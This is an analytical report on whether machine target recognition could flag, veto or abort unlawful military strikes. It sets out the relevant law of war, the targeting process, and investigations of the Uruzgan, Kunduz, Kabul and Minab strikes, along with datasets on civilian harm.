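# Can Machine Target Recognition Reliably Refuse Unlawful Strikes?

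## What a machine would have to recognise in order to refuse an unlawful strike

Automatic refusal is a proposed safeguard for weapons and for the software that helps soldiers choose targets. A machine would examine sensor data before or during a strike. If it recognised something that the law of war protects, such as a school, an ambulance or a soldier trying to surrender, it would warn the operator, block the release of the weapon or turn the weapon aside. This depends on target recognition, which is software that detects objects or people in sensor data and assigns them to classes. Engineers and lawyers have proposed several versions of the idea, and all of them meet the same early difficulty, which is that a camera often cannot pick up the reasons people and places have legal protection.

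Most of the relevant law is in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that states added to the Geneva Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes and interprets these rules, publishes the text. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but they accept much of it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they join the treaty.

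### The rules an attacker has to follow

Article 48 of Additional Protocol I sets out the basic rule of distinction. The parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets the first condition by its nature, so its shape is good evidence of its status. A hotel meets it only while troops are staying there, which cannot be judged from the building's shape. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives the example of a civilian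 vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a lawful target during the trip and a civilian object again afterwards, although its outline stays the same.

People are harder to classify. A civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities, and whether he is doing so can depend on his motive. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. Soldiers may attack him during the theft if he means to help the enemy but not if he is stealing for personal gain, and the two thefts could look identical from the air.

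Under Article 50(1) of the protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must also treat that person as one. Under Article 52(3), an attacker who doubts whether a house, school or place of worship is serving the enemy's military action must presume that it is not. States disagree about how much doubt triggers these rules, and Sari (2026) collects their positions in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Britain applies the rules only when the doubt is "substantial". Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not a lawful one, France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty, and the United States asks for an honest belief that rests on more than speculation. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on what is at stake in being wrong. That may be good law, but recognition software typically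 produces a score, and the law doesn't specify the score at which a machine should refuse, so somebody has to choose it.

Before attacking, those who plan or decide on the attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that no other rule protects it. This is Article 57(2)(a)(i), and Sari breaks it into four tasks:

- gathering information about the target;
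- judging how reliable that information is;
- deciding what the target is in law;
- confirming that the thing about to be hit is the thing that planners assessed.

The duty concerns the particular object. Even though everyone agrees that rocket launchers are military objectives, someone must still determine whether the shape on the screen is a launcher or a lorry. Recognition software could clearly help with the first and last tasks, but it would help much less with the third.

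Article 57(2)(b) is the closest existing law comes to a refusal function. As the ICRC summarises it, an attacker who learns that the target is not military, or that the civilian harm would be disproportionate, must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack. The duty falls on people, and in the ICRC's view a technical feature such as a self-deactivation mechanism does not in itself satisfy the obligation to take precautions. A commander therefore could not treat an installed veto as a substitute for watching the target.

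The proportionality rule permits some civilian deaths, but Article 51(5)(b) prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A machine can, at least in principle, count the people near a target. But the military advantage depends on the commander's plan and the rest of the battle, and deciding whether the harm is excessive in relation to it requires a value judgement. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, report that developers rarely build in safeguards for proportionality and argue that doing so may not be technically possible.

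Finally, Article 41 protects enemy fighters who are out of the fight (*hors de combat*): those in the attacker's power, those who clearly express an intention to surrender, and those who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. It covers anyone whom an attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as being in that position. Whether a machine could recognise this is disputed. The ICRC notes that there is no single agreed gesture of surrender. France and Belgium read a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada read it as a wish to negotiate. In sensor data, a soldier laying down a rifle may also look like a soldier about to raise one. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that machines can learn to recognise surrender, because the surrendering soldier has to make the intention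 clear and the usual signs are few and physical (weapon down, hands up, white flag). According to the article, some existing platforms already recognise them.

Both sides of this argument have in mind a weapon that attacks on its own unless it detects a surrender, so any gesture it misses can lead to a death. A refusal function that checks a human's decision to strike has an easier task. Even if it recognised only raised hands, it would stop some strikes, and when it missed a surrender the outcome would be the same as without it, provided the operator had not started to rely on it.

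### A mistaken strike and an unlawful strike

A mistaken strike hits protected people or objects that the attacker believes are a military target. A strike can be mistaken without being unlawful, or the reverse, though public argument tends to treat the two as the same thing.

A strike on a misidentified target can be lawful, because the duty to verify targets is a duty of effort. Sari recounts that the negotiators of the protocol considered a text under which attackers "shall ensure" that their targets are military, but rejected it as unrealistic and required what is feasible instead. Courts apply a matching standard to individuals, judging a commander on the information reasonably available when he decided. This is the Rendulic rule, which dates from the trial of German generals after the Second World War. So if a crew checks everything it can, concludes on good evidence that a lorry is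 carrying missiles, and kills a farmer, the misidentification is quite possibly lawful. Harm to bystanders near a correctly identified target (collateral harm) is a separate case, and can also be lawful if it is proportionate and the attacker took feasible steps to reduce it.

Under the Rendulic rule, remote attackers make more excusable mistakes, an odd result that *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* illustrates with the example of a wounded enemy. An infantryman clearing a trench can see and hear that the man is helpless and must spare him. A pilot overhead may not be able to tell, and the law does not require him to know what he could not have known. But a better sensor or a second opinion would be worth having in exactly these cases, because it could prevent deaths.

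Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, find that international courts have been inconsistent about when a mistaken killing becomes a crime, but have often accepted recklessness as enough. In the Galić case, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians does so "wilfully", but that mere negligence is not enough. The statute of the International Criminal Court sets a higher bar, requiring intent and knowledge unless a provision states otherwise. Whether a strike is criminal therefore also depends on the attacker's state of mind, which an image of the target cannot establish.

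The reverse case, an unlawful strike that looks normal, matters more for anyone designing a recogniser. For example, a tank may stand beside a full apartment block, where the expected deaths are out of all proportion to the value of one tank. The software would still correctly identify the tank. A headquarters building may have the right roof and coordinates, but the staff moved out a month ago and nobody has checked since. An officer may also order a strike on a bare hunch and happen to hit a genuine fighter. He has still failed to verify the target, and nothing in the image would show that.

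A recogniser can therefore at most detect facts that bear on legality, such as a playground, people of a child's height, raised hands, or a family walking towards the point of impact. The easiest to detect are probably the protective marks the protocol provides, such as the red cross on a medical ship or the three bright orange circles for dams and nuclear power stations. Even these are only evidence, because parties may leave the orange circles off, enemies sometimes abuse protective emblems although Articles 37 and 38 forbid it, and a dam can lose its special protection if the enemy uses it in regular, significant and direct support of military operations.

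Lawyers disagree about whether a machine may make legal judgments as well as factual ones. The ICRC holds that machines can carry out technical tasks but that people must determine whether an attack is lawful. Sari replies that this misdescribes the duty to verify, which mixes factual and legal steps at different stages, some of which can be delegated. The dispute matters most for machines that select and attack targets, because a machine that only refuses never has to certify an attack as lawful. Sari mentions the crudest version, a weapon programmed to disengage as soon as it detects any risk to civilians. It would not have to judge proportionality, but it would refuse many attacks that the law allows. Sari also expects it to cope better with civilians than with civilian objects, which are much harder to avoid.

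### From nomination to impact

How much a refusal could achieve depends on when in the process it occurs. Sari describes NATO's procedure for planned strikes, and other Western forces use a similar one.

The targeting process begins when an analyst proposes a person, vehicle or building as a target. Intelligence staff then assemble a folder on it. For a person or a compound, the folder may include a pattern of life, which is a picture of the routine there built from prolonged surveillance. Analysts use it to infer who is a fighter and where civilians are. Other staff then check how accurate and recent the sources are. In the next step, validation, a board with legal advice decides whether the target is a lawful military objective. Validation also uses the no-strike list, a database of protected places, such as schools and hospitals, that nobody may attack without special review, but the list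 protects only places that someone has entered in it.

Planners then choose a weapon and prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm the weapon would do to civilians and civilian objects nearby. The estimate informs the proportionality assessment, and the commander approves a final list. The estimate covers only the people around the target, because planners assume at this step that the target has been correctly identified. If analysts have mistaken a family for a cell of fighters, the estimate leaves out the harm to that family.

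Validation may come days or weeks before the attack, and everyone involved up to that point has worked from a file. Positive identification comes just before the attack, when the crew uses cameras, electronic signals or other means to reach reasonable certainty that the object in front of them is the approved target. Sari cites the researcher Merel Ekelhof, who observes that a force can sometimes make a positive identification from a single intelligence source that does not show the object to be a lawful target. A crew can also correctly identify the building in the file when the file is wrong about that building; press reports attribute the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, partly to outdated intelligence. Because of this risk, the Danish and Norwegian manuals tell their forces that they must still verify a target that is on an approved list.

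Unexpected targets go through a faster process. One team may quickly find, track, assess and attack a target, with the legal review, collateral damage estimate and approval combined into a single decision. The team has fewer chances to catch an error, so a machine check might help most here, though it would also have the least time to run.

### Alert, veto and abort

Machine refusal can vary in strength. An alert warns the operator, who can ignore it. Software could raise one at almost any stage, even weeks before a strike, for instance by comparing the coordinates in a target folder with a current map of schools. An alert that early only requires someone to check the target again.

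A veto blocks the release of the weapon at the moment of attack, based only on what the aircraft's sensors and the mission data show then. If a force allows its people to proceed anyway, their decision to do so is an override. An alert or a veto probably changes the legal position of the person who overrides it, because the warning becomes part of the information available to the commander. A mistake that would have been reasonable without the warning is then harder to excuse.

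An abort diverts or disarms a weapon already in flight. It is the only one of these measures that can help when civilians walk into the target area after release. Hathaway and Khan treat such cases as a separate category in their analysis of American civilian-casualty records. An abort is also the most demanding measure, because the weapon needs its own sensor or a data link, enough time, and somewhere safer to go. Some weapons do break off attacks by themselves. Sari relays the manufacturer's account that the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles until it detects a hostile radar, abandons its attack if the radar stops transmitting. It does this because it has lost its target, without any check on whether the law protects whatever lies below.

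The source of the machine's information matters as much as its position in the sequence. An alert system that relies on the same outdated database as the analysts will pass the same bad target. This is a shared error, in which human and machine both go wrong because they depend on the same wrong data or the same poor view. A camera on the weapon provides a fresh view of the target, though only briefly.

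### How to score a refusal

The catch rate is the share of mistaken strikes that the machine flags or refuses. The false refusal rate is the share of lawful strikes on correctly identified targets that it flags or refuses. Developers can usually raise the catch rate by making the software more cautious, but this also raises the false refusal rate, so a figure for either means little without the other.

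Both definitions depend on whether the attacker identified the target correctly, because that is what a recogniser can get right or wrong. They therefore leave out disproportionate attacks such as the strike on the tank beside the apartment block, which is unlawful even though the target was correctly identified. Allowing or stopping such a strike doesn't change a machine's catch rate, so software could score very well on both measures and still allow every disproportionate attack.

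The remaining quantity is the base rate, the share of all planned strikes that are mistaken before any machine check. It depends on the armed force and the war it is fighting, so a developer cannot measure it in a laboratory. The practical value of the other two rates depends on it, because the rarer mistaken strikes are, the larger the proportion of the machine's refusals that will block lawful ones.

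## What investigations of four mistaken strikes found

American forces carried out all four strikes, apparently believing each time that they were attacking a military target. Military investigators reconstructed the strikes in Uruzgan, Kunduz and Kabul from cockpit recordings, chat logs and interviews. For the strike at Minab, in Iran, the public has only leaks, outside analysis and a United Nations report. The cases show fairly concretely what information a refusal function would have had. In Uruzgan, Kunduz and Minab, someone had already recorded a fact that should have stopped or at least delayed the attack, but the people deciding either never received it or set it aside. Kabul is a harder case because the video contained very little that could have corrected the main error.

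### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

US Army Kiowa helicopters fired on three vehicles travelling on a road in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. The passengers were civilians, including women and children. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the American military's investigation, put the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 wounded. Other American counts were 15 or 16 dead.

A Special Forces team and its Afghan partners had landed before dawn near the village of Khod. Intercepted radio traffic suggested that a Taliban commander was gathering fighters nearby, and the crew of an AC-130 gunship noticed vehicles moving together some miles away. A Predator drone took over watching the vehicles. Its crew sat at an Air Force base in Nevada, while analysts called screeners watched the same video in Florida and typed what they saw into a chat room. The captain commanding the Special Forces team relied on what the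 Predator crew passed on by radio.

The crew watched the convoy for more than three hours, which is ample time by the standards of a battle. During those hours they assembled a small pattern of life, and it went wrong in steps:

1. The vehicles flashed their headlights at one another, which the aircrews read as fighters signalling.
2. The passengers stopped and prayed. The drone crew took this as a sign of Taliban preparing for combat, although a great many Afghan travellers would stop to pray at that hour.
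3. Most of the people visible were men, so the crew reported about twenty "military-aged males". The label describes sex and apparent age, but over the radio it sounded like a count of fighters.
4. The crew searched the picture for rifles and found shapes that might have been rifles.
5. The screeners reported children. The crew doubted it and complained that the screeners were quick to call out children but slow to call out weapons. By the time the report reached the ground team, the children had become adolescents, and the team's air controller remarked that a boy of twelve or thirteen with a weapon was just as dangerous.
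6. The convoy turned away from Khod, and the watchers wondered whether it was trying to outflank the team.

This is confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Step 6 shows it most clearly. If driving towards the troops meant an attack and driving away meant a flanking move, no route could have counted in the drivers' favour, so the convoy's direction was not evidence of anything. The crew did receive contrary evidence, but they held it to a higher standard, requiring proof that a child was present while keeping a possible rifle in their account without proof.

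The captain concluded that the convoy threatened his team and cleared the helicopters to attack. The helicopters hit two of the vehicles before the aircrews saw women in bright clothing and stopped firing.

The captain had the authority to wait, and probably the time, since the vehicles were miles away and moving farther off. McHale most sharply criticized the people who were supposed to inform the captain. He called the Predator crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional", and he faulted two command posts for failing to give the captain the evidence and analysis that would have shown the convoy was no threat. The helicopter pilots could have declined to fire, but they had arrived late and knew mostly what others had told them.

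To raise an alert, a machine would have had to detect a child in the Predator's video. Human screeners had found one there, but the crew had already heard this and dismissed it, so an alert would only have repeated it. A child in a vehicle also doesn't prove that the men beside him are civilians. A simpler check might have worked better. Software that plotted the convoy against the position of the troops could have shown the distance between them growing, without having to recognise anyone. It would also have mattered which aircraft carried the check. A veto built into the Kiowa helicopters, which had the weapons, would have had to rely on a brief view of three vehicles with most of the passengers inside. The hours of video and the screeners' messages were on the Predator's network.

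### Kunduz, 3 October 2015

The strike in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, differed from the others because nobody needed to interpret anyone's behaviour. An AC-130 gunship shelled a trauma hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). By MSF's final count, the shelling killed 42 people: 24 patients, 14 staff and 4 people caring for relatives. The American investigation, which US Central Command released in redacted form in April 2016, found that the crew fired 211 shells in about half an hour, but MSF says the attack lasted about an hour.

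The Taliban had seized the city days earlier. American special forces were supporting Afghan troops who wanted to clear an Afghan intelligence service compound that they believed the Taliban were holding. The hospital stood a few hundred metres away. MSF had given the American military the hospital's coordinates, most recently on 29 September, and the hospital was on the no-strike list.

According to the investigation and a November 2015 summary by General John Campbell, then the American commander in Afghanistan, a series of ordinary faults left the crew without the safeguard of that list. The gunship took off early to help troops under fire, so the crew left without a proper briefing or the no-strike data for the city. Its communications equipment then failed in flight, so the crew could not send video or exchange electronic messages. The pilots believed someone had fired a missile at them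 and moved to a wider orbit, where the aiming system was less accurate. When the crew entered the correct coordinates of the intelligence compound, the sensors pointed at an open field.

So the crew looked for a building that matched the ground team's verbal description. The nearest large one was the hospital. Through infrared and low-light cameras, they saw people walking about but no hostile activity. Later the aircraft returned to its original orbit, and the same coordinates now pointed the sensors at the right compound, which gave the crew their best chance to discover the error from the air. They noticed that the two locations didn't match and asked the ground team for more description, but stayed with the hospital. Campbell said they had become fixated on the physical description and were no longer relying on the coordinates. As in Uruzgan, an early belief persisted despite good evidence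 against it, though here the belief was about which building was the target.

The ground commander could have stopped the attack, but he couldn't see the building and thought the gunship was firing at the intelligence compound. Neither he nor the crew had the no-strike list, but his headquarters at Bagram did. About a minute before opening fire, the crew radioed that it was about to engage and read out the target's coordinates, which were the hospital's. Nobody at headquarters checked them against the list. MSF staff began telephoning American officers about ten minutes into the shelling, but the gunship had finished firing by the time headquarters understood the mistake.

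Of the four strikes, the one at Kunduz would have required the simplest check by a machine. Software holding the no-strike list could have measured the distance from the radioed coordinates to each entry and found a match in well under a second. But the list was at Bagram rather than on the aircraft, and an officer would have had to type in the coordinates, which arrived by voice. The software would also have needed the position the guns were aimed at. If it had been given the coordinates in the original request instead, it would have approved the attack, because the request named a legitimate target.

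A camera-based recogniser on the gunship would have had a much poorer chance of recognising the hospital. MSF had flags on the roof and kept the lights on, but the American investigation found no red cross or red crescent that the crew could readily see at night. In infrared, the hospital appeared as a large building in a walled compound with people moving between the doors, and an occupied headquarters could look the same. Still, the shelling went on long enough that even a late objection, if it had stopped the attack after five minutes, would probably have saved many of the people who died.

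### Kabul, 29 August 2021

A Hellfire missile from an American drone hit a white Toyota Corolla in the courtyard of a Kabul house, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid group. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, reviewed the strike and announced his conclusions in November 2021, but the Pentagon kept his full report classified. In September, *New York Times* journalists had reconstructed Ahmadi's day from security-camera footage and interviews with his colleagues, and their account explains most of what the drones recorded.

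Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from the local branch of Islamic State had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. American commanders expected another attack at any moment and had received repeated intelligence reports about a white Corolla. On the morning of the 29th, analysts saw one at a compound they associated with the group. As many as six Reaper drones followed it for about eight hours.

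| What the drones showed | How the analysts read it | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla stops at a suspect compound | The driver is in contact with the cell | Ahmadi calls at the home of his employer's country director |
| Someone hands over a dark bag | It resembles the bag used in the airport bombing | The bag holds a laptop |
| The car makes several stops and changes passengers | The cell is moving people and supplies | Ahmadi is driving colleagues to and from work |
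| Men load heavy containers into the boot | They are loading explosives | They are loading water for Ahmadi's household |
| The car pulls into a courtyard near the airport | The attackers are getting into position | Ahmadi is home |

After the strike, officers cited a second, larger explosion as proof that the car had held a bomb. The military later judged that a gas tank in the courtyard was the more likely cause.

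Said found no violation of the law of war. He attributed the deaths to errors of execution combined with confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. The table shows how the bias works on weak clues, and an example with invented numbers shows how far it can mislead even a careful analyst. Suppose that one in 10,000 white Corollas in Kabul carried a bomb that day, and that analysts noted five independent suspicious things about one of them, each twice as likely if the driver was a bomber as if he wasn't. Together they multiply the odds of a bomb by 2⁵, or 32, which makes the chance roughly 1 in 300. An analyst who feels that each clue is *ten* times as likely for a bomber multiplies the odds by 100,000 and arrives at about 91%. The real analysts didn't start from a random car, because they had the link to the compound. But that link was mistaken, and every later interpretation depended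 on it. Once they thought the driver was a bomber, the containers looked like explosives, which made them more certain about the driver.

US forces watched the car for eight hours, a short time in which to learn Ahmadi's routine. General Kenneth McKenzie, who headed US Central Command, said afterwards that the threat had left no time to study the pattern of life as his forces would for a planned strike. A week of surveillance might have shown Ahmadi making the same rounds every working day.

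The strike cell, the group of officers and analysts controlling the attack, believed that the courtyard held no children. Said found that the video showed a child there about two minutes before launch, but that the child was easy to miss unless the viewer was looking for one. The cell's commander could have stopped the strike at that point. CNN reported that a CIA warning about civilians arrived seconds before impact. Among other changes, Said recommended placing a "red team" in such cells to argue against the prevailing view.

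A machine could have objected to this strike on either of two grounds. First, it might have spotted the child, who was barely visible in the data. Software that examines every frame for small figures seems well suited to catching details that tired or preoccupied people overlook. But this would have been a warning about bystanders, and officers who believed that a car bomb was about to reach a crowded airport might have gone ahead anyway, or waited for the car to leave the courtyard and hit it with Ahmadi inside.

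To correct the misidentification, the machine would have needed information that the containers held water and that the driver worked for a charity. The cameras could not see into a closed container. A register of aid workers' homes and offices, if one had existed and the machine had had access to it, could have cast doubt early in the day on the suspicion about the compound. Without such information, a better classifier would have correctly labelled the car, man, bag and container, and the strike would have looked just as justified.

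### Minab, 28 February 2026

On the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. The attack began at 9.45 that morning, and the school was hit an hour later, according to the provincial governor, cited by Amnesty International. It was a Saturday, the start of the Iranian working week, and the children were in class. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12, and that three missiles struck the compound in quick succession.

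Counts of the dead vary a little. The local prosecutor gave 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Orenstein's figure, from March, is at least 165.

The Pentagon has not published its own findings. According to Shalev, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, and UN investigators wrote to Washington three times without getting a reply. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) noted that five months after the strike, the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released any results. *Newsweek* reported in late November that the findings were still unpublished. The account below is therefore less certain than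 the other three. Much of it comes from officials who spoke anonymously, some of whom may have had reasons to shift the blame.

#### The outdated entry

The school building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the base was still in use next door. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that, according to a preliminary American finding, officers at Central Command had created the coordinates for the strike from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. That agency maintains the database of potential targets. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* explains that each target in the database has a "basic encyclopedia" designation.

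There were many chances to correct the entry. Amnesty found that the school had been separate from the rest of the compound since at least 2016, according to Dawn's *Minab school strike violated humanitarian law*. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth from 2017, Newswav reports. The Decoder, relaying the *Los Angeles Times*, says that an American analyst flagged the changes in 2019 using a digital tool with no link to the official target database. The note therefore never reached the people who used that database to build strike targets.

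The other attacks on the base appear to have gone as planned. Satellite images show at least six precise hits inside the naval compound and another on the school at its edge. Planners had aimed at the school because of an error in the database, and the weapon hit it accurately.

The most awkward report for the idea of machine refusal came in July, when three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform already contained alerts that intelligence on Iranian targets was years old and needed checking again. Senior officials bypassed the alerts for "expediency", which contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026). If the sources are right, some form of alert was in place and people overrode it. The reports do not make clear whether the warnings singled out the school or covered a large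 batch of old entries. This matters because dismissing a warning about one building is a decision about that building, but an officer who dismisses a general notice about thousands of files may never have looked at the school's.

#### What Maven did

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose and rank targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to American officials, the Pentagon used Maven in the Iran campaign to identify top-priority targets and help select the weapons. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's language model Claude ran inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

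None of this establishes how the software handled the school. Bloomberg investigated the causes in September 2026. A Russian-language summary of its findings, Kalinin's (2026) *Провал разведки и технологий* ("A failure of intelligence and technology"), lists outdated data, satellite images and Maven together as things the Pentagon had relied on, and describes the errors as "fatal". An account in heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* attributes the strike to a database entry rather than a language model. It says that nobody had updated the entry for years and that a system like Maven then processed it at high speed without enough human review. *Outlook India* reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

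These accounts may be compatible, but they point to different remedies. If Maven only ranked an entry that was already wrong, the original error was human and Maven probably sped up its approval. If software examined recent satellite images and still classified the building as military, recognition failed, which would be a much stronger argument against a machine veto. If the platform raised a warning that officials dismissed, the technology worked roughly as its designers intended. The published evidence favours the first explanation, in which an outdated entry moved through the process too quickly, but it can't rule out the other two.

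#### What else is in dispute

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe American forces committed a war crime at Minab. Its account of the false belief differs from the leaks. According to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the mission found that the United States relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and failed to verify it sufficiently. Planners could have believed both that the commander was there that day and that an old database entry was right about the building's use, and the entry might have made his presence seem more plausible. But if the commander was the real reason for the strike, updating the entry alone might not have prevented it.

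The mission found no evidence of military use of the school and described the site as "clearly identifiable" as civilian (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran That Killed 123 Children*). It concluded that the United States struck "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", which goes beyond negligence and amounts to recklessness. President Trump said in June that "nobody" had attacked the school intentionally. That could be true without contradicting the mission's finding, because recklessness doesn't require an intention to hit a school.

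Lawyers have not settled the matter. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. In November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) returned to the question of whether the available evidence shows a violation of humanitarian law in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, and discussed American accountability separately in *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*. Officials reportedly bypassed warnings, which is central because a warning makes a mistake harder to excuse.

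#### Who or what could have objected

Several people could have stopped this strike before launch: whoever maintained the database entry, the officers at Central Command who turned it into coordinates, and the officials who reportedly bypassed the warnings. The base was a fixed installation and the Americans chose when to start the war, so on the leaked account they had far more time than the crews in Afghanistan. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Pentagon had also closed a programme that called for mapping civilian presence before attacks.

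To refuse the strike, a machine needed only the information that the building was a school. Commercial satellite images and an analyst's note showed this, but the database entry the planners used apparently did not. Software that relied on the same database would have repeated the error, but software that checked the coordinates against an independent map of schools, or looked for changes in the images since the last review, would have had good grounds to flag the strike. Since the strike, Central Command has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

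A camera on the missile is a less promising safeguard. The pupils were indoors, so the camera would have had to recognise the building as a school from its roof and yard in the last moments of flight, while other missiles were hitting the military base beside it.

### What case reports cannot show

Inquiries usually begin when deaths become hard to ignore, as they did in all four of these cases, so these strikes are not a random sample. MSF is an international organisation with its own lawyers and press office. Foreign reporters could reach the Kabul house, and their work contradicted the Pentagon's initial defence of the strike. The military admitted its error a week after the *New York Times* published its reconstruction. In Uruzgan, the aircrews saw women among the survivors while the attack was still under way. If a missile kills two farmers on a remote road, the only record may be of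 two dead fighters. Known mistakes therefore probably involve more victims, more children and more recognisable buildings than undiscovered ones, which would make them look easier for a machine to catch than mistaken strikes in general.

The reports also contain almost no information about strikes that went right. Other crews have presumably watched men who really were fighters pray at dawn, load containers into a car and drive off by an odd route. Others will have seen a possible child and held fire, with no public report written afterward. The reports therefore cannot be used to estimate a false refusal rate. A rule such as "object whenever a screener mentions a child" would have flagged the Uruzgan strike, but McHale's investigation does not show how many lawful strikes it would also have blocked.

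Hindsight also makes the mistake look easier to catch than it was. An investigator who knows that the car was carrying water can search eight hours of video for the frame with the child in it. The strike cell had footage from six drones, dozens of threat reports and no way of knowing which two minutes would matter. A machine would have faced the same footage in the same order. It would have had to issue a warning at the right moment, without having issued so many earlier that the officers had stopped listening.

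## How often people misidentify civilians, and why the rate is unknown

Four famous strikes can't show which errors are common. Several larger collections of incidents, some with hundreds or thousands of entries, are better evidence, and the same errors recur across them. But published figures for the share of harmful incidents caused by misidentification range from 4% to about half, and none of them gives misidentifications as a share of all strikes.

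### Two thousand incidents

CNA, a nonprofit that runs a research centre for the US Navy, has studied civilian harm for about two decades. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) report in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* that its collection covers about 2,000 real incidents.

The method came from the study of friendly fire. After the 1991 Gulf War, in which American weapons caused a significant fraction of American casualties, CNA's analysts learned to reconstruct such accidents from investigation reports, data recorded by weapons systems and press accounts. After 2003 they began studying civilian harm, starting with shootings at checkpoints and near convoys in Iraq. They later added operations of every kind in Afghanistan, then Mosul, Raqqa, Somalia and the Saudi-led coalition's campaign in Yemen. Their collection therefore includes both planned air strikes and cases such as a soldier firing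 on a car that hasn't slowed down.

Between 2006 and 2008, American and allied forces in Afghanistan tried to reduce civilian casualties, but the number of incidents kept rising. CNA's reconstructions showed that about half the time, the attackers had mistaken civilians for fighters. Officers had assumed that the victims were bystanders near valid targets. A more precise weapon doesn't protect a civilian who has been misidentified as the target. The figure of one half applies to Afghanistan around 2008 and can't be applied to all 2,000 incidents.

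Lewis and Ilachinski divide misidentification into two kinds. In a misperception, the attackers take civilians for a threat because of their appearance, their behavior or other information. At checkpoints, for example, drivers failed to stop because they hadn't noticed a soldier waving through the dust, and some read a green warning laser as a signal to go. In a misassociation, the attackers have correct information about a real target but attach it to the wrong people. A drone crew may follow a fighter's car into traffic and end up following someone else's. One team may also describe a target to another team that then finds a different building matching the description, as happened at Kunduz.

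The rest is collateral harm. In most of the cases CNA reviewed, attackers had not expected any civilian harm. Sometimes planners overlooked people who were already inside a building, or people arrived between the estimate and the attack. In a hurried attack, the crew may have had little chance to look. Other victims, whom CNA calls transient civilians, walked or drove into the target area around the moment of the strike. In the remaining cases, the weapon missed, did more damage than planners had calculated, or set off explosives stored at the target (a secondary explosion).

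CNA's short 2023 summary, *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, identifies twelve pathways to harm, about as many as the variants in the 2022 report. It says that every incident followed at least one of them and that AI could "at least partially" mitigate all twelve. Partial mitigation is a low bar, and the claim seems to be expert opinion rather than a test result. In the 2022 report, Lewis and Ilachinski used their own judgement to match protective measures to types of software.

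Anyone designing a safeguard should worry about displacement, in which the safeguard prevents harm in one place and causes it in another. In one episode in CNA's work, forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots after a few of them harmed civilians. But the shots had been one of the few ways soldiers could alert a driver, and without them civilian harm rose overall.

### The Pentagon's files from Iraq and Syria

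Hathaway and Khan used a smaller set of records that can be counted more exactly. Khan, a journalist, sued the Pentagon to obtain its assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. Military reviewers had accepted a little over 200 as credible, meaning that a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians, and had rejected about 1,100. Khan then reported for *The New York Times* from the sites of 60 accepted incidents and about three dozen that the military had rejected or not yet assessed.

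| Cause | In the cases the Pentagon accepted | At the sites Khan visited |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | 4% of cases | 17% of incidents, with nearly a third of deaths and injuries |
| Failure to detect civilians | A fifth of cases | 37% of credible cases, with nearly three-quarters of deaths and injuries |
| Secondary explosions | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of deaths and injuries |
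| Someone entering the picture after launch | More than half of cases, with 10% of casualties | No figure |

The shares overlap because a strike can go wrong in more than one way.

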